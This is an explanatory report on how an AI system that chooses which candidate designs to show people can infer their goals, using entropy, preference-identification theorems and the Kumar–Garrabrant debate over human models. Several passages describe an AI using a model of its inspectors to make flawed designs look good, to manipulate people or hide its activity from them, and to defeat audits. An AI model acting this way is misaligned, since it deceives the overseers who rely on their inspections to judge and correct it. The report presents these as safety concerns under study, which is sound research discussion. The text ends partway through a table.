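# What an AI system can learn about people's goals by choosing which options to show them

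## The setting: a solver that decides what people see

Many AI systems propose candidate answers to a task (molecules for a drug, proofs, floor plans, drafts of a letter), and a person picks one, accepts it or sends it back. This report calls such a system a solver, the person the chooser, and the set of candidates shown at one time the menu. Retail researchers, who study the same situation with shelves and shoppers, call the menu an "assortment". A solver can usually produce far more candidates than anyone has time to look at, so someone or something has to narrow them down to a menu, and often the solver does it.

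A pick is also evidence about the person who made it. An engineer who takes the cheaper of two designs reveals a little about how much money matters, even if nobody asked. If the solver varies its menus on purpose, the picks become the results of an experiment on the chooser. The question is how much the solver can learn this way, and how much sooner than somebody who only reads through old picks. The answer matters to researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm. Some of them would like a solver to know as little as possible about the people it works for, while others have spent years getting systems to learn people's preferences faster.

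### A bridge and eight possible goals

Suppose a solver designs road bridges and an engineer picks from the designs it offers. At the start, the solver has no information about three of the engineer's preferences: whether low building cost matters more than low upkeep, whether keeping piers out of the river matters more than keeping the spans short and simple, and whether a plain bridge is better than a striking one. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible goals, which we assume are equally likely. Goal reconstruction means working out which of the eight the engineer has.

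The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, and its unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in any yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The entropy of a set of possibilities is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them, where p is the probability of each. Eight goals with a probability of 1/8 each have an entropy of 8 × 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Entropy is lower when some goals are more likely than others. If the solver gave one goal a probability of 1/2 and spread the rest evenly over the other seven, the entropy would be about 2.4 bits.

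Assume for now that the engineer never makes a mistake. The solver shows two designs that differ only in that one is cheap to build and the other is cheap to maintain. Either pick rules out four of the eight possible goals, which gives the solver 1 bit of information and leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Showing the same pair again adds nothing, however many times the solver does it, because the engineer will always make the same pick. Showing three pairs, each varying a different one of the three features, narrows the eight goals to four, then two, then one.

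Many pairs provide less than one bit of information. Suppose the engineer would prefer one design to its rival under only one of the eight goals. With probability 1/8, the engineer picks that design and the solver learns the goal. With probability 7/8, the engineer picks the rival, which leaves seven possible goals and log₂ 7, or 2.81, bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.46 bits, down from 3, so the pair provides 0.54 bits. The average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another is called their mutual information. Here the variables are the goal and the pick. When a solver computes this figure before showing a menu, it is called the menu's expected information gain. If one design in a pair is worse under every goal, the expected information gain is zero, because the solver could have predicted the pick.

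People make mistakes, and the standard way to allow for them is the logit choice model, in which people pick better options more often but not always. Each design has a utility u, a number for how much the engineer likes it. The chance that the engineer picks a given design is e^u for that design divided by the sum of e^u over the whole menu. If three designs have utilities 2, 1 and 0, the engineer picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With two designs, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, where only the gap in utility matters. With no gap, the engineer picks each design half the time. A gap of 1 raises the better design's share to 73%, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%.

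Put the last figure into the example. The engineer now picks against their own goal one time in ten, so a single pick leaves four goals sharing a probability of 0.9 and the other four sharing 0.1. The entropy of that is 2.47 bits, and the pick brought in 0.53, about half of what an error-free one would have. At a gap of 1 it would have brought only 0.16, and some such ceiling applies to every pick by a fallible chooser. Repeating a pair does now have a use, since repeats average out the slips. They still only home in on the answer to one question, so the total stays within 1 bit as long as slips are equally common under every goal. (If they aren't, the frequency of slips hints at how strongly the engineer feels, and a long enough run could reveal more.)

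Menus can arise in three ways. A passive log is a record of menus and picks where nobody selected the menus to learn about the chooser. For example, the solver might have shown the two designs it rated soundest each time. Such a log might contain all three useful pairs, or it might repeat the same contrast a thousand times, in which case a thousand error-free picks provide less information than picks from three well-chosen menus. In a fixed design, someone selects informative menus in advance and shows them regardless of the early picks. In an adaptive design, each menu depends on the picks before it.

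For the eight goals above, adapting gains nothing, because the three questions are independent and the system has to ask all three. Adapting does help if the engineer cares only about the distance between piers, and the ideal distance is equally likely to be any of eight values, from 30 to 100 metres in steps of 10. Offered two spans, the engineer takes the one nearer the ideal. A fixed design needs seven pairs (30 against 40, 40 against 50, and so on), since leaving one out would make two neighbouring ideals impossible to tell apart. An adaptive design starts with 60 against 70, halves the remaining range with each choice, and finishes after three pairs.

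### The case for a solver that knows nothing about people

People may have reason to keep those three bits from the solver, even though information about what the engineer wants would seem to make it a better solver. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives the fullest case for withholding such information. Kumar was a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but the core of its argument applies to any system whose work people have to check.

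It starts by distinguishing what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good after an hour's reading. A human model is information inside an AI system about how people judge, approve or choose, so it belongs with the procedures. An example of a human model is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes.

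Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using a powerful AI system to design the mass transit for a new city. The system's makers aren't sure they have solved every safety problem, so they run it in a closed test environment, on invented data for an ordinary city and then for some outlandish ones. It produces sensible-looking transit plans, with supporting arguments and metrics. Should the makers now run it on the real city and build what it proposes?

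In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, what people's approval of a plan shows depends heavily on whether the system has a human model. A system without one had no means of aiming at approval, so a plan that people approve of is decent evidence that the system is competent at transit planning. A system with one can win approval either by making the plan good or by making it look good to the particular people who will inspect it. The two mostly overlap. When they don't, the system may overfit to the human model at the expense of the design, and this danger grows as bad plans that look good become easier to compose relative to good ones. This error is more worrying than the reverse because the inspection itself uses human judgement, and nobody has a separate way to measure whether a plan satisfies people's actual preferences.

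Suppose, for illustration, that half of the designs a bridge solver could produce are good. If the solver has no model of the engineer, bad designs look good only by accident, and the engineer's inspection passes 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Now suppose the solver has a model of what engineers look for and uses it to present bad designs so well that 80% of them pass, while good designs still pass 90% of the time. The engineer is as careful as before, but a design that passes is now good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%.

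People here lose what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. In their account, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them. They compare this to an exam score, which reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied the material, but skill at passing exams if the student studied past exams. In the second case, the higher the score, the less it indicates about the student's knowledge of the material.

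Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely. When people find a flaw in a test output, they reject it, debug the system and inspect the next version's output. Over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the inspectors miss, even if no version contains any information about inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker and less worrying than in-loop optimisation, where the system itself searches for outputs that fit its model of the judge, and does so far more often. A rough count in bits supports them. An engineer who rejects three versions and keeps the fourth has selected one out of four, which is 2 bits of selection. A solver that scores a million candidates against a model of the engineer's approval before showing one has applied about 20 bits.

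Menus fall somewhere between the two. The picks come from outside the solver, as rejections do, but a solver that stores them and uses them to choose its next menu is building a human model. In the bridge example, it finishes that model after three picks. It can also learn things other than the engineer's real aims. When two designs differ in how reassuring their upkeep charts look, the engineer's pick can carry up to one bit, just as it can when they differ in how much upkeep they need, but information about what reassures the engineer spoils an audit.

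Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a bug in a system with detailed information about what people value could do more harm than a bug in one that only has information about puzzles. Their toy example is a flipped sign on the objective. A good psychological model also makes it much easier to hide activity from people or manipulate them, and a sufficiently faithful simulation of a person might be able to suffer. They did not consider any of these worries decisive. They concluded that human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all, which makes it "a configuration bit that should probably be set early". MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reprinted this passage.

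Garrabrant later debated the matter with Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, and Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant's emphasis had shifted somewhat, to the problem that an overseer looking inside a system that models people can't easily tell legitimate reasoning about people from reasoning about how to manipulate them. Garrabrant thought it more feasible to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, perhaps with twenty years of serious effort. If a solver was supposed to think only about steel and wind, an overseer could then at least recognise thoughts about people as misbehaviour.

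### What the critics answer

The simplest objection is that a solver is less useful when it knows less about what people want. Suppose each of the eight goals has its own best bridge. A solver with no information about the engineer's goal proposes the right bridge first in one case out of eight. With 1 bit of information it does so in one case out of four, with 2 bits in one out of two, and with 3 bits every time. The engineer could look through all eight designs instead, but a goal that takes 20 bits to specify would mean looking through over a million, so the information has to reach the solver somehow. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They say it is unclear how to tell a system what to do in a complex domain without drawing on information about what people want, and that a written objective usually leaves out something people care about. Shah, summarizing the 2021 conversation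 that Bensinger published, also thought that systems without human models would struggle with many useful tasks, though the conversation hardly covered the point.

Developers may be unable to avoid human models, because a product without them is less useful and competitors will keep using them. Avoiding them looks feasible if nearly everyone agrees to it, or if one developer is so far ahead that it can give up some performance, but it would be risky to count on either. A reader of the conversation asked what incentive companies would have to use such methods instead of whatever gives the best results most quickly and cheaply, and added that regulators would struggle to write rules about such technical differences. Shah replied that both speakers knew about these incentives, and guessed that Garrabrant would say any plan has to include some hard step.

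Shah's main objection was that a system's position on a scale from 0 to 10 for how much it models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback. A system that people train to do physics will mostly learn physics, while one they train for sales or marketing will learn about people no matter who does the grading. Garrabrant argued that if people grade only results, those results can be fairly independent of human psychology, but if they also grade the reasoning behind them, the system has to learn a good deal about the graders. Shah accepted this and guessed that grading the reasoning might multiply the information about people tenfold for physics but add something like 1% for sales, while saying the number was made up.

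Bridge design is somewhere in the middle of that scale. A solver could learn about load and corrosion from a physics simulator, but whether the town wants a striking bridge is not a question of physics. If Shah is right about the task, a solver with the job "design a bridge that will stand" should learn little about engineers, while for one with the job "design the bridge this engineer will choose", modelling people is the whole task. So it matters which of these jobs the solver's makers reward when they count accepted designs.

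Keeping a system ignorant of people also rules out some kinds of supervision. A system whose reasoning people review and correct will learn about them while satisfying them, and Shah thought this kind of supervision could add a lot of safety. Shah also expected a system without human models to be safer than one with them when it is only somewhat smarter than people, but more frightening when it is far smarter, since a very capable system that sought resources could learn about people quickly once that became useful.

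*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), an essay on AI systems that answer questions by predicting what a person would say, objects to hiding such information. Some leakage seems inevitable, because the things people make show how people think. The essay likens the plan to "security through obscurity", the bad practice in computer security of relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. Safety would likewise depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. Kumar and Garrabrant had also noticed that the specification for a transit system reveals something about the people who will use it, and that even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever wrote them. They thought a system that grew up in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to form human models than one that learned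 from human text and video. By that standard, a present-day language model is a poor starting point for a solver, because it has already learned from human text.

These replies criticized the remedy more than the diagnosis. Shah agreed that a system which models people is close to one that manipulates them, and that it makes sense to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But Shah doubted that doing without human models was likely to work, and so preferred to put the effort into better oversight. Garrabrant thought the chance of saving the world with systems that don't model people was small but not negligible, and that more researchers should try because so few were doing so.

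### The opposite aim

Much of the field has meanwhile been trying to get information about people's goals into AI systems. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Bensinger describes in his introduction to the transcript. In this framework, an AI system starts out unsure of its reward function (the formula that scores how well things are going) and learns it by interacting with a person who knows it. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) explains that the system chooses actions with high expected information gain because it will score better once it knows the reward function. Designers therefore don't need to add a separate incentive to learn about the person.

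If such a system chose the bridge menus, it would follow the earlier arithmetic by dropping the repeated pair, showing the three that split the goals evenly, and stopping once the engineer's goal was clear. Researchers in preference learning would consider this good behavior, because the engineer answers three questions instead of three hundred and the solver doesn't act on a guess about what the engineer wants. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* lists caution as one advantage of this approach. A system that remains unsure of the true reward should act conservatively, and so avoid optimizing a proxy so hard that it no longer tracks what people care about. The review also restates the concern about audits, that agreement with human judgement is a poor test of a system that may be using its model of humans to produce that agreement.

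The review lists several conditions for the hopeful version. The person must have a true goal and know what it is, the system must start with that goal among the possibilities it considers, and its assumptions about how behaviour reflects goals must be correct. Once the system has learned all it can, it stops being tentative and maximises the goal it has inferred. The bridge example shows what can happen when the true goal is not among the possibilities. Suppose the engineer cares most about clearance in a flood, which appears in none of the eight goals, and picks whichever design in each pair sits higher above the water. After three picks, the solver's uncertainty has fallen from 3 bits to zero, but it has settled on the wrong goal.

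## Theory: which preferences menus can tell apart

The eight bridge goals were convenient because they came from three separate questions, and one pair of designs could answer each. Often a solver can assume only that the engineer could rank the available designs from best to worst, and it has to find out the ranking. Economists have worked out what menus can reveal about such a ranking when the chooser never makes a mistake.

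Here, an experiment is a fixed list of menus, and the chooser takes the best option from each. If two rankings lead to the same pick from every menu, the experiment can't distinguish them. It therefore sorts the possible rankings into groups, and the picks reveal only which group contains the chooser's ranking.

### Three designs and six rankings

There are six ways to rank an arch, a beam bridge and a cable-stayed bridge. A menu of all three designs reveals the favourite but not the order of the other two, so it sorts the six rankings into three groups of two. A menu of only the arch and the beam bridge sorts them into two groups of three. Showing all three pairs is enough to recover the whole ranking.

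| Menus shown | Groups that the picks can separate |
| --- | --- |
| A, B and C together | ABC, ACB / BAC, BCA / CAB, CBA |
| A or B | ABC, ACB, CAB / BAC, BCA, CBA |
| A or B; A or C | ABC, ACB / CAB / BAC / BCA, CBA |
| A or B; A or C; B or C | all six separately |

If the solver has already shown all three pairs, the full menu is redundant, because the solver can predict the pick.

With six equally likely rankings, a choice from the full menu provides log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, and a choice from a pair provides 1 bit. A pair can still be more useful for some purposes. Suppose C turns out to be too expensive, and the solver only needs to know whether the engineer prefers A to B. Offering just A and B always answers this, but the full menu doesn't when the engineer picks C, which happens a third of the time.

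Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, argue that a rational experimenter can care about either kind of result, subject to three principles. A more informative experiment should never be worse, an experiment's value should depend only on what it could reveal, and the value of narrowing the possibilities to some group shouldn't depend on what a different choice would have revealed. They prove that anyone who accepts these principles and averages over chance in the usual way must assign each group a value and rank experiments by their expected value. Expected information gain is one special case, and the chance of settling a particular yes-or-no question is another.

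### Why a menu separates more than it was meant to

Suppose the solver's makers want it to learn whether A is the engineer's favourite, and nothing else. They need a menu that puts ABC and ACB in one group and the other four rankings in another, but no such menu exists. The full menu separates people who like B best from people who like C best. The pair A or B separates CAB from BAC, and the other two pairs also split the four rankings that don't start with A.

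*Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Ujjwal Kumar, 2026) gives a general rule for which groupings are possible. Ujjwal Kumar is an economist at the University of Bonn, not the Ramana Kumar who wrote about human models. If the six rankings are at the corners of a hexagon in the order ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC, each edge joins two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbouring designs. Every pair of designs swaps on two opposite edges, once at the bottom of the ranking and once at the top. For example, B and C swap between ABC and ACB, where A is above them, and between BCA and CBA, where A is below them.

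Only a menu of B and C can separate ABC from ACB, because an engineer with either ranking would pick A from any menu that contained it. The same menu also separates BCA from CBA, so a solver that learns how engineers who like the arch most rank the other two designs must also learn how engineers who like it least rank them.

Only the full menu can separate BCA from CBA without separating ABC from ACB, and it also separates every other pair of rankings that differ by a swap of their top two options. So a grouping of the six rankings has to meet two conditions. If it separates two rankings that differ by a swap of their bottom two options, it must also separate the two that differ by the same swap at the top. If it separates a pair that differs by a swap at the top but not the matching pair at the bottom, it must separate all three pairs that differ by a swap at the top.

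The groups also have to be connected, meaning that single swaps can lead from any ranking in a group to any other without leaving the group. For example, ABC and CBA can't form a group by themselves, because they are exact opposites and every menu separates them. Of the 203 ways to sort six rankings into groups, only 15 meet the conditions, including the one that puts all six in a single group, which requires no menus.

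With four designs, the hexagon becomes a solid with 24 corners, whose faces are squares and hexagons. A square comes from two independent swaps, such as swapping the top two designs and swapping the bottom two. A menu separates one edge of a square exactly when it separates the opposite edge, since the order of the bottom two doesn't affect the choice between the top two.

The hexagons now involve three consecutive designs in a longer ranking, and they constrain one another. If a grouping separates a swap in the upper two of these places but not the same swap in the lower two, the experiment must contain a menu with all three designs. In the smallest case of this pattern for a given three designs, that menu must consist of those three and everything ranked below them. The menu also separates swaps on other hexagons, and the grouping must allow all of those separations. Kumar calls this requirement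 face consistency and proves that a connected grouping is possible if and only if it is face consistent.

The proof also shows how to construct the experiment. Wherever two rankings in different groups differ only in their last two places, the experiment must include the pair of designs in those places, because no other menu can separate the two rankings. It must also include the larger menus that the hexagons require. Every other experiment that produces the same grouping contains all of these menus, so this experiment is the unique smallest one. It is also the cheapest, whatever the individual menus cost, as long as adding a menu never lowers the total cost.

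Suppose the solver may learn everything except how people who like the arch (A) best rank the other two designs. It then has to offer a choice between A and B, a choice between A and C, and a choice among all three. These menus sort the possible rankings into five groups, and only ABC and ACB share a group.

### Favourites, shortlists and the best two

Kumar applies the rule to shortlists. Suppose the engineer can also turn down every bridge and keep the ferry, and call a design acceptable if the engineer prefers it to the ferry. A solver looks for an unranked shortlist of acceptable designs. The shortlist must include every design the engineer prefers to one already on it, and it can't be empty if any design is acceptable. The method for choosing the shortlist can't depend on the designs' names.

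The solver can learn only two such shortlists without also learning more about the ranking. One contains just the favourite, which the solver can find by offering all the designs and the ferry in a single menu. The other contains every acceptable design, which the solver can find by offering each design separately against the ferry. If there are m designs, the solver cannot learn just the list of the best k for any k strictly between 1 and m.

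The case of three acceptable designs and k = 2 shows why. ABC gives the shortlist A and B, while ACB gives A and C. To separate them, the solver needs a menu with B and C but without A. That menu also separates BCA from CBA, although both give the shortlist B and C.

A solver can still learn the best two designs by showing every pair, which reveals the whole ranking. But it can't learn only which two are best, and this matters to anyone who wants to use small experiments to protect a chooser's privacy. With three acceptable designs, a fixed set of menus that always identifies the best two must include all three pairs, so it also reveals the order of all three.

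An adaptive solver does somewhat better. It shows A and B, then shows the loser against C. Whichever option loses the second time is the worst of the three. If that is C, the solver knows the full ranking. Otherwise it doesn't know the order of the best two. If all six rankings are equally likely, this happens two times out of three. This grouping of rankings isn't among the 15 above, so Kumar's theorem, which is about fixed lists, doesn't limit what adaptive solvers can separate. But even an adaptive solver can't separate people only by whether A is their favourite, because any first menu already splits the people who would say no.

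### Asking instead of showing

If the solver asks people what they prefer, they may have a reason to answer falsely when the answer affects what they get. Suppose an engineer gets A for answering yes to "is A your favourite?" and a coin toss between B and C for answering no. An engineer who ranks B first, A second and C last should truthfully say no, but one who dislikes risk may say yes to avoid ending up with C. *Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021) studies when an experimenter can reward people so that the truth is always their best answer.

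No other reward rule fixes this reliably. If the experimenter makes no assumptions about how people judge the odds of a random draw, rewards can elicit truthful answers for exactly those groupings that menus can produce. To do this, the experimenter collects a pick from each menu, draws one menu at random and gives the person their pick from it. The experimenter can therefore always elicit the full ranking, but not truthful answers to many coarser questions, including "is A your favourite?".

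An experimenter can learn more by using a lottery whose odds everyone knows and trusts. They can ask a person for the worst of the three designs, then toss a fair coin between the other two. Lying would give the person's true worst design a one-half chance of being chosen, whereas honesty rules it out. The answer reveals the person's best two designs without their order, which ordinary menus cannot do. But the method works only if the person believes the odds are exactly equal. Someone who suspects that one answer makes their favourite slightly more likely may give that answer, true or not. A town also seems unlikely to choose its bridge by tossing a coin, though the method might suit cheaper things such as sample products.

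### Accepting some surplus information

Most solvers can learn more than they need, as long as the picks answer the question. In *Minimal Experiments*, Healy and Leo (2022) look for the smallest experiment that answers it. Their main theorem, which Kumar credits to their 2026 article *Which experiments test a model?*, is that an experiment answers the question if and only if it separates every two neighbouring rankings that give different answers. Checking neighbours is enough because any two rankings that an experiment leaves in the same group are connected by a path of single swaps inside that group. If the two gave different answers, the answer would change at some swap along the path, and the rankings on either side of that swap would be neighbours that the experiment had failed to separate.

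To find the experiment with the fewest menus, the solver can label each edge of the hexagon (or of its larger relatives) with all the menus that separate its two ends. It then looks for the smallest set of menus that includes at least one from every edge where the answer changes. For "is A the favourite?", the answer changes on two edges. The full menu is on both, so it is enough by itself, though it also reveals some unneeded information about B and C. For "is A anything but last?", the two edges have no menu in common, so the solver needs two menus, {A, B} and {A, C}.

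Larger menus can reduce the number of questions needed. Healy and Leo consider how to measure, to the nearest percentage point, how likely someone thinks an event is. The usual method uses 100 questions, each offering a choice between $10 if the event happens and a stated chance of $10. Adding a third option to each question, $10 if the event doesn't happen, cuts the number of questions to 50.

Assumptions also reduce the number of questions needed. For example, if bridges can span 30, 60 or 90 metres, the solver might assume that every engineer has an ideal span and likes a bridge less the further its span is above or below that ideal. The 60-metre bridge then never ranks last, which leaves four possible rankings. The solver can identify an engineer's ranking with two menus, one offering all three bridges and the other offering only the 30-metre and 90-metre bridges.

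If the assumption is false, the solver may never detect the error. An engineer who ranks them 30, 90, 60 would pick 30 both times, and the solver would record the ranking as 30, 60, 90. The solver that overlooked flood clearance had the same problem. In an example with the same structure, Healy and Leo show that testing the assumption while also identifying the ranking requires all three pairs, so the assumption no longer reduces the number of pairs needed.

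### What error-free picks leave out

Picks contain no information about designs the solver never shows, unless some assumption connects them to designs it does show. With a fourth bridge, D, there are 24 possible rankings. If the solver shows all three pairs of A, B and C, it can separate the rankings into six groups of four, but the rankings within each group differ only in D's position, so it can't tell them apart.

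To guarantee the full ranking with menus fixed in advance, the solver has to show every pair of designs on its own, since any two might be the ones the person ranks last. That means 45 pairs for ten designs and 499,500 for a thousand. This is impractical for a solver that keeps inventing new candidates, so it has to assume something about why people prefer some designs to others, as in the first example, which described bridges by cost, piers and appearance.

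A ranking also doesn't show how strongly the engineer prefers one design to another. Suppose one engineer gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 10, 1 and 0. If neither makes mistakes, they pick identically from every menu of these designs. A menu offering either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C could tell them apart. If both judge a gamble by its average utility, the toss is worth 5 to each, so the first takes B and the second takes the toss. Payró and Piermont's examples use menus of gambles like these. The other clue to strength of preference is how often a fallible chooser makes mistakes, but it is useful only if the solver has the right model of how mistakes depend on utility.

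### Many people in one record

So far, every pick has come from one engineer with one ranking. A company with many customers may know only what share of them picked each option from each menu. Even exact shares for every possible menu can fit several different populations.

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, give an example with four transport policies: a regional rail line, better buses, a congestion charge and bike lanes. There are four kinds of voters, all of whom rank rail and buses above the other two policies. The columns on the right show three possible populations.

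| Voters | Ranking | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activists | rail, buses, charge, bikes | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Incrementalists | buses, rail, bikes, charge | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Suburban commuters | rail, buses, bikes, charge | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Urban commuters | buses, rail, charge, bikes | 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

In each population, 5/8 of voters prefer rail to buses and 3/8 prefer the charge to bike lanes. No menu reveals any other disagreement, so the populations produce the same vote shares on every menu. These shares show how many voters hold each preference but not how many hold both, so suburban commuters could make up anywhere from 1/4 to 5/8 of the population.

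Caradonna and Turansick prove that any two populations with the same choice shares on every menu differ only by a series of exchanges of one kind. Each exchange involves two rankings that have the same options in the top places but order those options differently, and also order the remaining options differently. Swapping the lower parts of the two rankings creates two new ones, and moving equal shares of the population from the old pair to the new pair leaves every choice share unchanged. An exchange requires at least four options, because the upper and lower parts must each contain at least two. With only three options, the choice shares determine what share of the population holds each ranking.

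This doesn't matter if the solver shows everyone the same menu and only has to predict the shares, because all three populations give the same answer. It does matter if the solver tailors a second menu to what someone picked from the first, since that depends on how preferences go together, which the shares don't reveal. Keeping each person's picks linked solves the problem for people with stable rankings. For example, a voter who picks rail over buses and bikes over the charge must be a suburban commuter. Linking doesn't help when a person's ranking changes at random from one pick to the next, because even their linked picks then provide only a set of shares.

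Another remedy is to assume that some rankings don't occur. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes several restrictions that work, such as assuming that everyone judges gambles by their average utility. But for plain rankings, Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that the fraction of all rankings an analyst can allow while still getting a unique answer falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows.

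The shares can mislead if the solver matches menus to people's preferences. Suppose half of 100 engineers prefer A to B and half prefer B to A. The solver shows this pair to 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and sends the other 50 a menu of unrelated designs. Then 80% of the engineers who see the pair choose A. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) points out that the usual tests of whether people choose consistently assume that menus don't depend on preferences, so a test may fail because of the matching.

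Records of how often each menu appeared considerably narrow the range of possible preferences. In this example, 40 of the 100 engineers picked A, 10 picked B and 50 never saw the pair, so the share who prefer A must lie between 40% and 90%. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* derives the tightest such bounds in general and shows that enough variation between markets can reduce them to a single answer. It leaves open whether a platform that keeps changing its menus as it learns would produce that variation on its own.

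## Theory: how many bits one choice can carry

Even if a set of menus can distinguish every possible goal, identifying a person's goal may take many choices, especially if the person makes mistakes. Information theory sets a minimum number of choices, which depends on the size of the menus and how often the person errs.

### The limit set by the size of the menu

Mutual information is symmetric, so a pick gives as many bits about the goal as the goal would give about the pick. That amount is the solver's uncertainty about the pick beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain given the goal. The remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so a pick never gives more information than its own entropy. With k options on the menu, the entropy is highest when all the picks are equally likely, and then it is log₂ k bits. A pick from two designs therefore carries at most 1 bit, from four at most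 2, and from eight at most 3. If the engineer can also reject the whole menu, rejection counts as another option, so a menu of four can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

T picks from menus of k options can come out in k^T different ways, so together they carry at most log₂ k^T = T × log₂ k bits. This limit on the picks is the same whoever selects the menus. An adaptive solver works out each menu from the earlier picks, so its menus add no information about the engineer beyond those picks. If a colleague who knows the engineer selects the menus, the menus may also reveal something about the engineer, but that information comes from the colleague. Specifying one goal in a million takes 19.9 bits, so finding it takes at least 20 pairs or 10 menus of four, even if the chooser makes no errors.

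Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a version of this limit for a different purpose. They trained language models with rewards that depended on coin tosses, so the rewards held no information about which answers were correct. But a researcher who then looks at the test results and keeps the best of several training runs lets some of that information back in, and they wanted to know how much. Call the answer checker V, the list of N candidates C, and the number of the selected candidate K, so that the candidate itself is C_K. Their "selection bits" lemma is:

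I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N

Here I is mutual information, H is entropy, and "| C" means the list is already known. Anyone with the list can find the selected candidate from its number, so the candidate can't carry more information than the number does. The number can't carry more than its entropy, which is at most log₂ N if it has N possible values. Selecting one of eight runs therefore conveys at most 3 bits. For a solver, V is the engineer's goal and C is the menu.

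Mao and colleagues add that this doesn't limit how much better the selected candidate can be, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. In their experiments, one version of the open model OLMo-2 started at 13.5% on arithmetic problems. After training with random rewards, eight runs averaged about 40%, and the best reached 77.5%. Selecting the best of eight runs takes three bits, and it improved the score by about 37 percentage points over picking a run at random. Similarly, a solver might learn only a few bits about an engineer, including the one thing that decides whether a design gets built.

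### Adding mistakes

A choice among k options provides less than log₂ k bits if the chooser sometimes makes mistakes. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) calculate how much less in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*. In their model, each option is a list of features and the chooser has a weight for each feature. The option with the highest weighted total is the "true answer" to the menu, but the chooser sometimes picks another one.

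The theory makes three assumptions about the mistakes people make when choosing. First, a person's goal and the menu together determine the true answer. Second, given the true answer, the person's actual pick doesn't depend on anything else about the goal or on earlier picks. Third, different true answers lead to different patterns of picks, since otherwise the picks would reveal nothing.

The information from a menu is then the entropy of the actual pick minus the average entropy that mistakes alone would cause. Suppose the engineer errs 20% of the time and the solver assigns each design in a pair a 50% chance of being the better one. The pick has an entropy of 1 bit. Mistakes alone would cause 0.72 bits, the entropy of an event with a probability of 0.2, so the menu provides 0.28 bits of information.

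This calculation depends only on the solver's predicted shares for the true answers and the pattern of mistakes. A pair that splits the possible goals evenly by upkeep cost therefore gives exactly as much information as one that splits them evenly by colour. The channel capacity, C, is the highest value that any predicted shares could give. If the uncertainty about the goal starts at H, then after K picks it is on average at least H − K × C, whether or not the menus depend on earlier picks.

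It also follows that a greedy solver, which always shows the menu with the highest expected information gain, does as well as any planner. No history of picks can make a later menu yield more than C, so a solver that gains C every time cannot do better by planning ahead. In many other problems a greedy solver does worse than a planner, because a weak first question can set up a much better second one.

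This requires a menu with the right shares each time. The right shares are equal when mistakes fall evenly on the other options. Pallone and colleagues prove that a menu with equal shares always exists if the experimenter can make up options with any combination of features. A shop with fixed stock may not have such a menu, but a solver that generates its own designs is closer to this ideal. With only eight possible goals, though, even a solver that can generate any design can't always find equal shares. Once one goal has a probability of 0.7, no pair of options can split the probability in half, so the last fraction of a bit takes longer to get.

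The split doesn't have to be even. With 20% errors, a pair that the solver expects to split 60 to 40 provides 0.27 bits, about 96% of the maximum. An 80 to 20 split provides 0.18 bits, and a 95 to 5 split provides 0.06.

### Counting the picks

An error rate of 20% is realistic for at least some choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Two independent judgements, each with a 20% chance of error, would also agree 68% of the time, because both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. This is only a rough estimate of the error rate, since some people may have changed their minds in three days, and someone who makes the same mistake twice looks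 consistent.

The table below applies the 20% error rate to menus of different sizes, with the errors spread evenly over the wrong options. For a menu of four, uncertainty about whether the pick is right contributes 0.72 bits of entropy, and uncertainty about which wrong option was picked adds 0.2 × log₂ 3 = 0.32 bits. Subtracting both from the 2 bits that an error-free choice could carry leaves 2 − 1.04 = 0.96 bits.

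| Options on the menu | Bits per pick, no errors | Bits per pick, 20% errors | Fewest picks for 8 goals, 20% errors | Fewest picks for a million goals, 20% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 4 | 21 |
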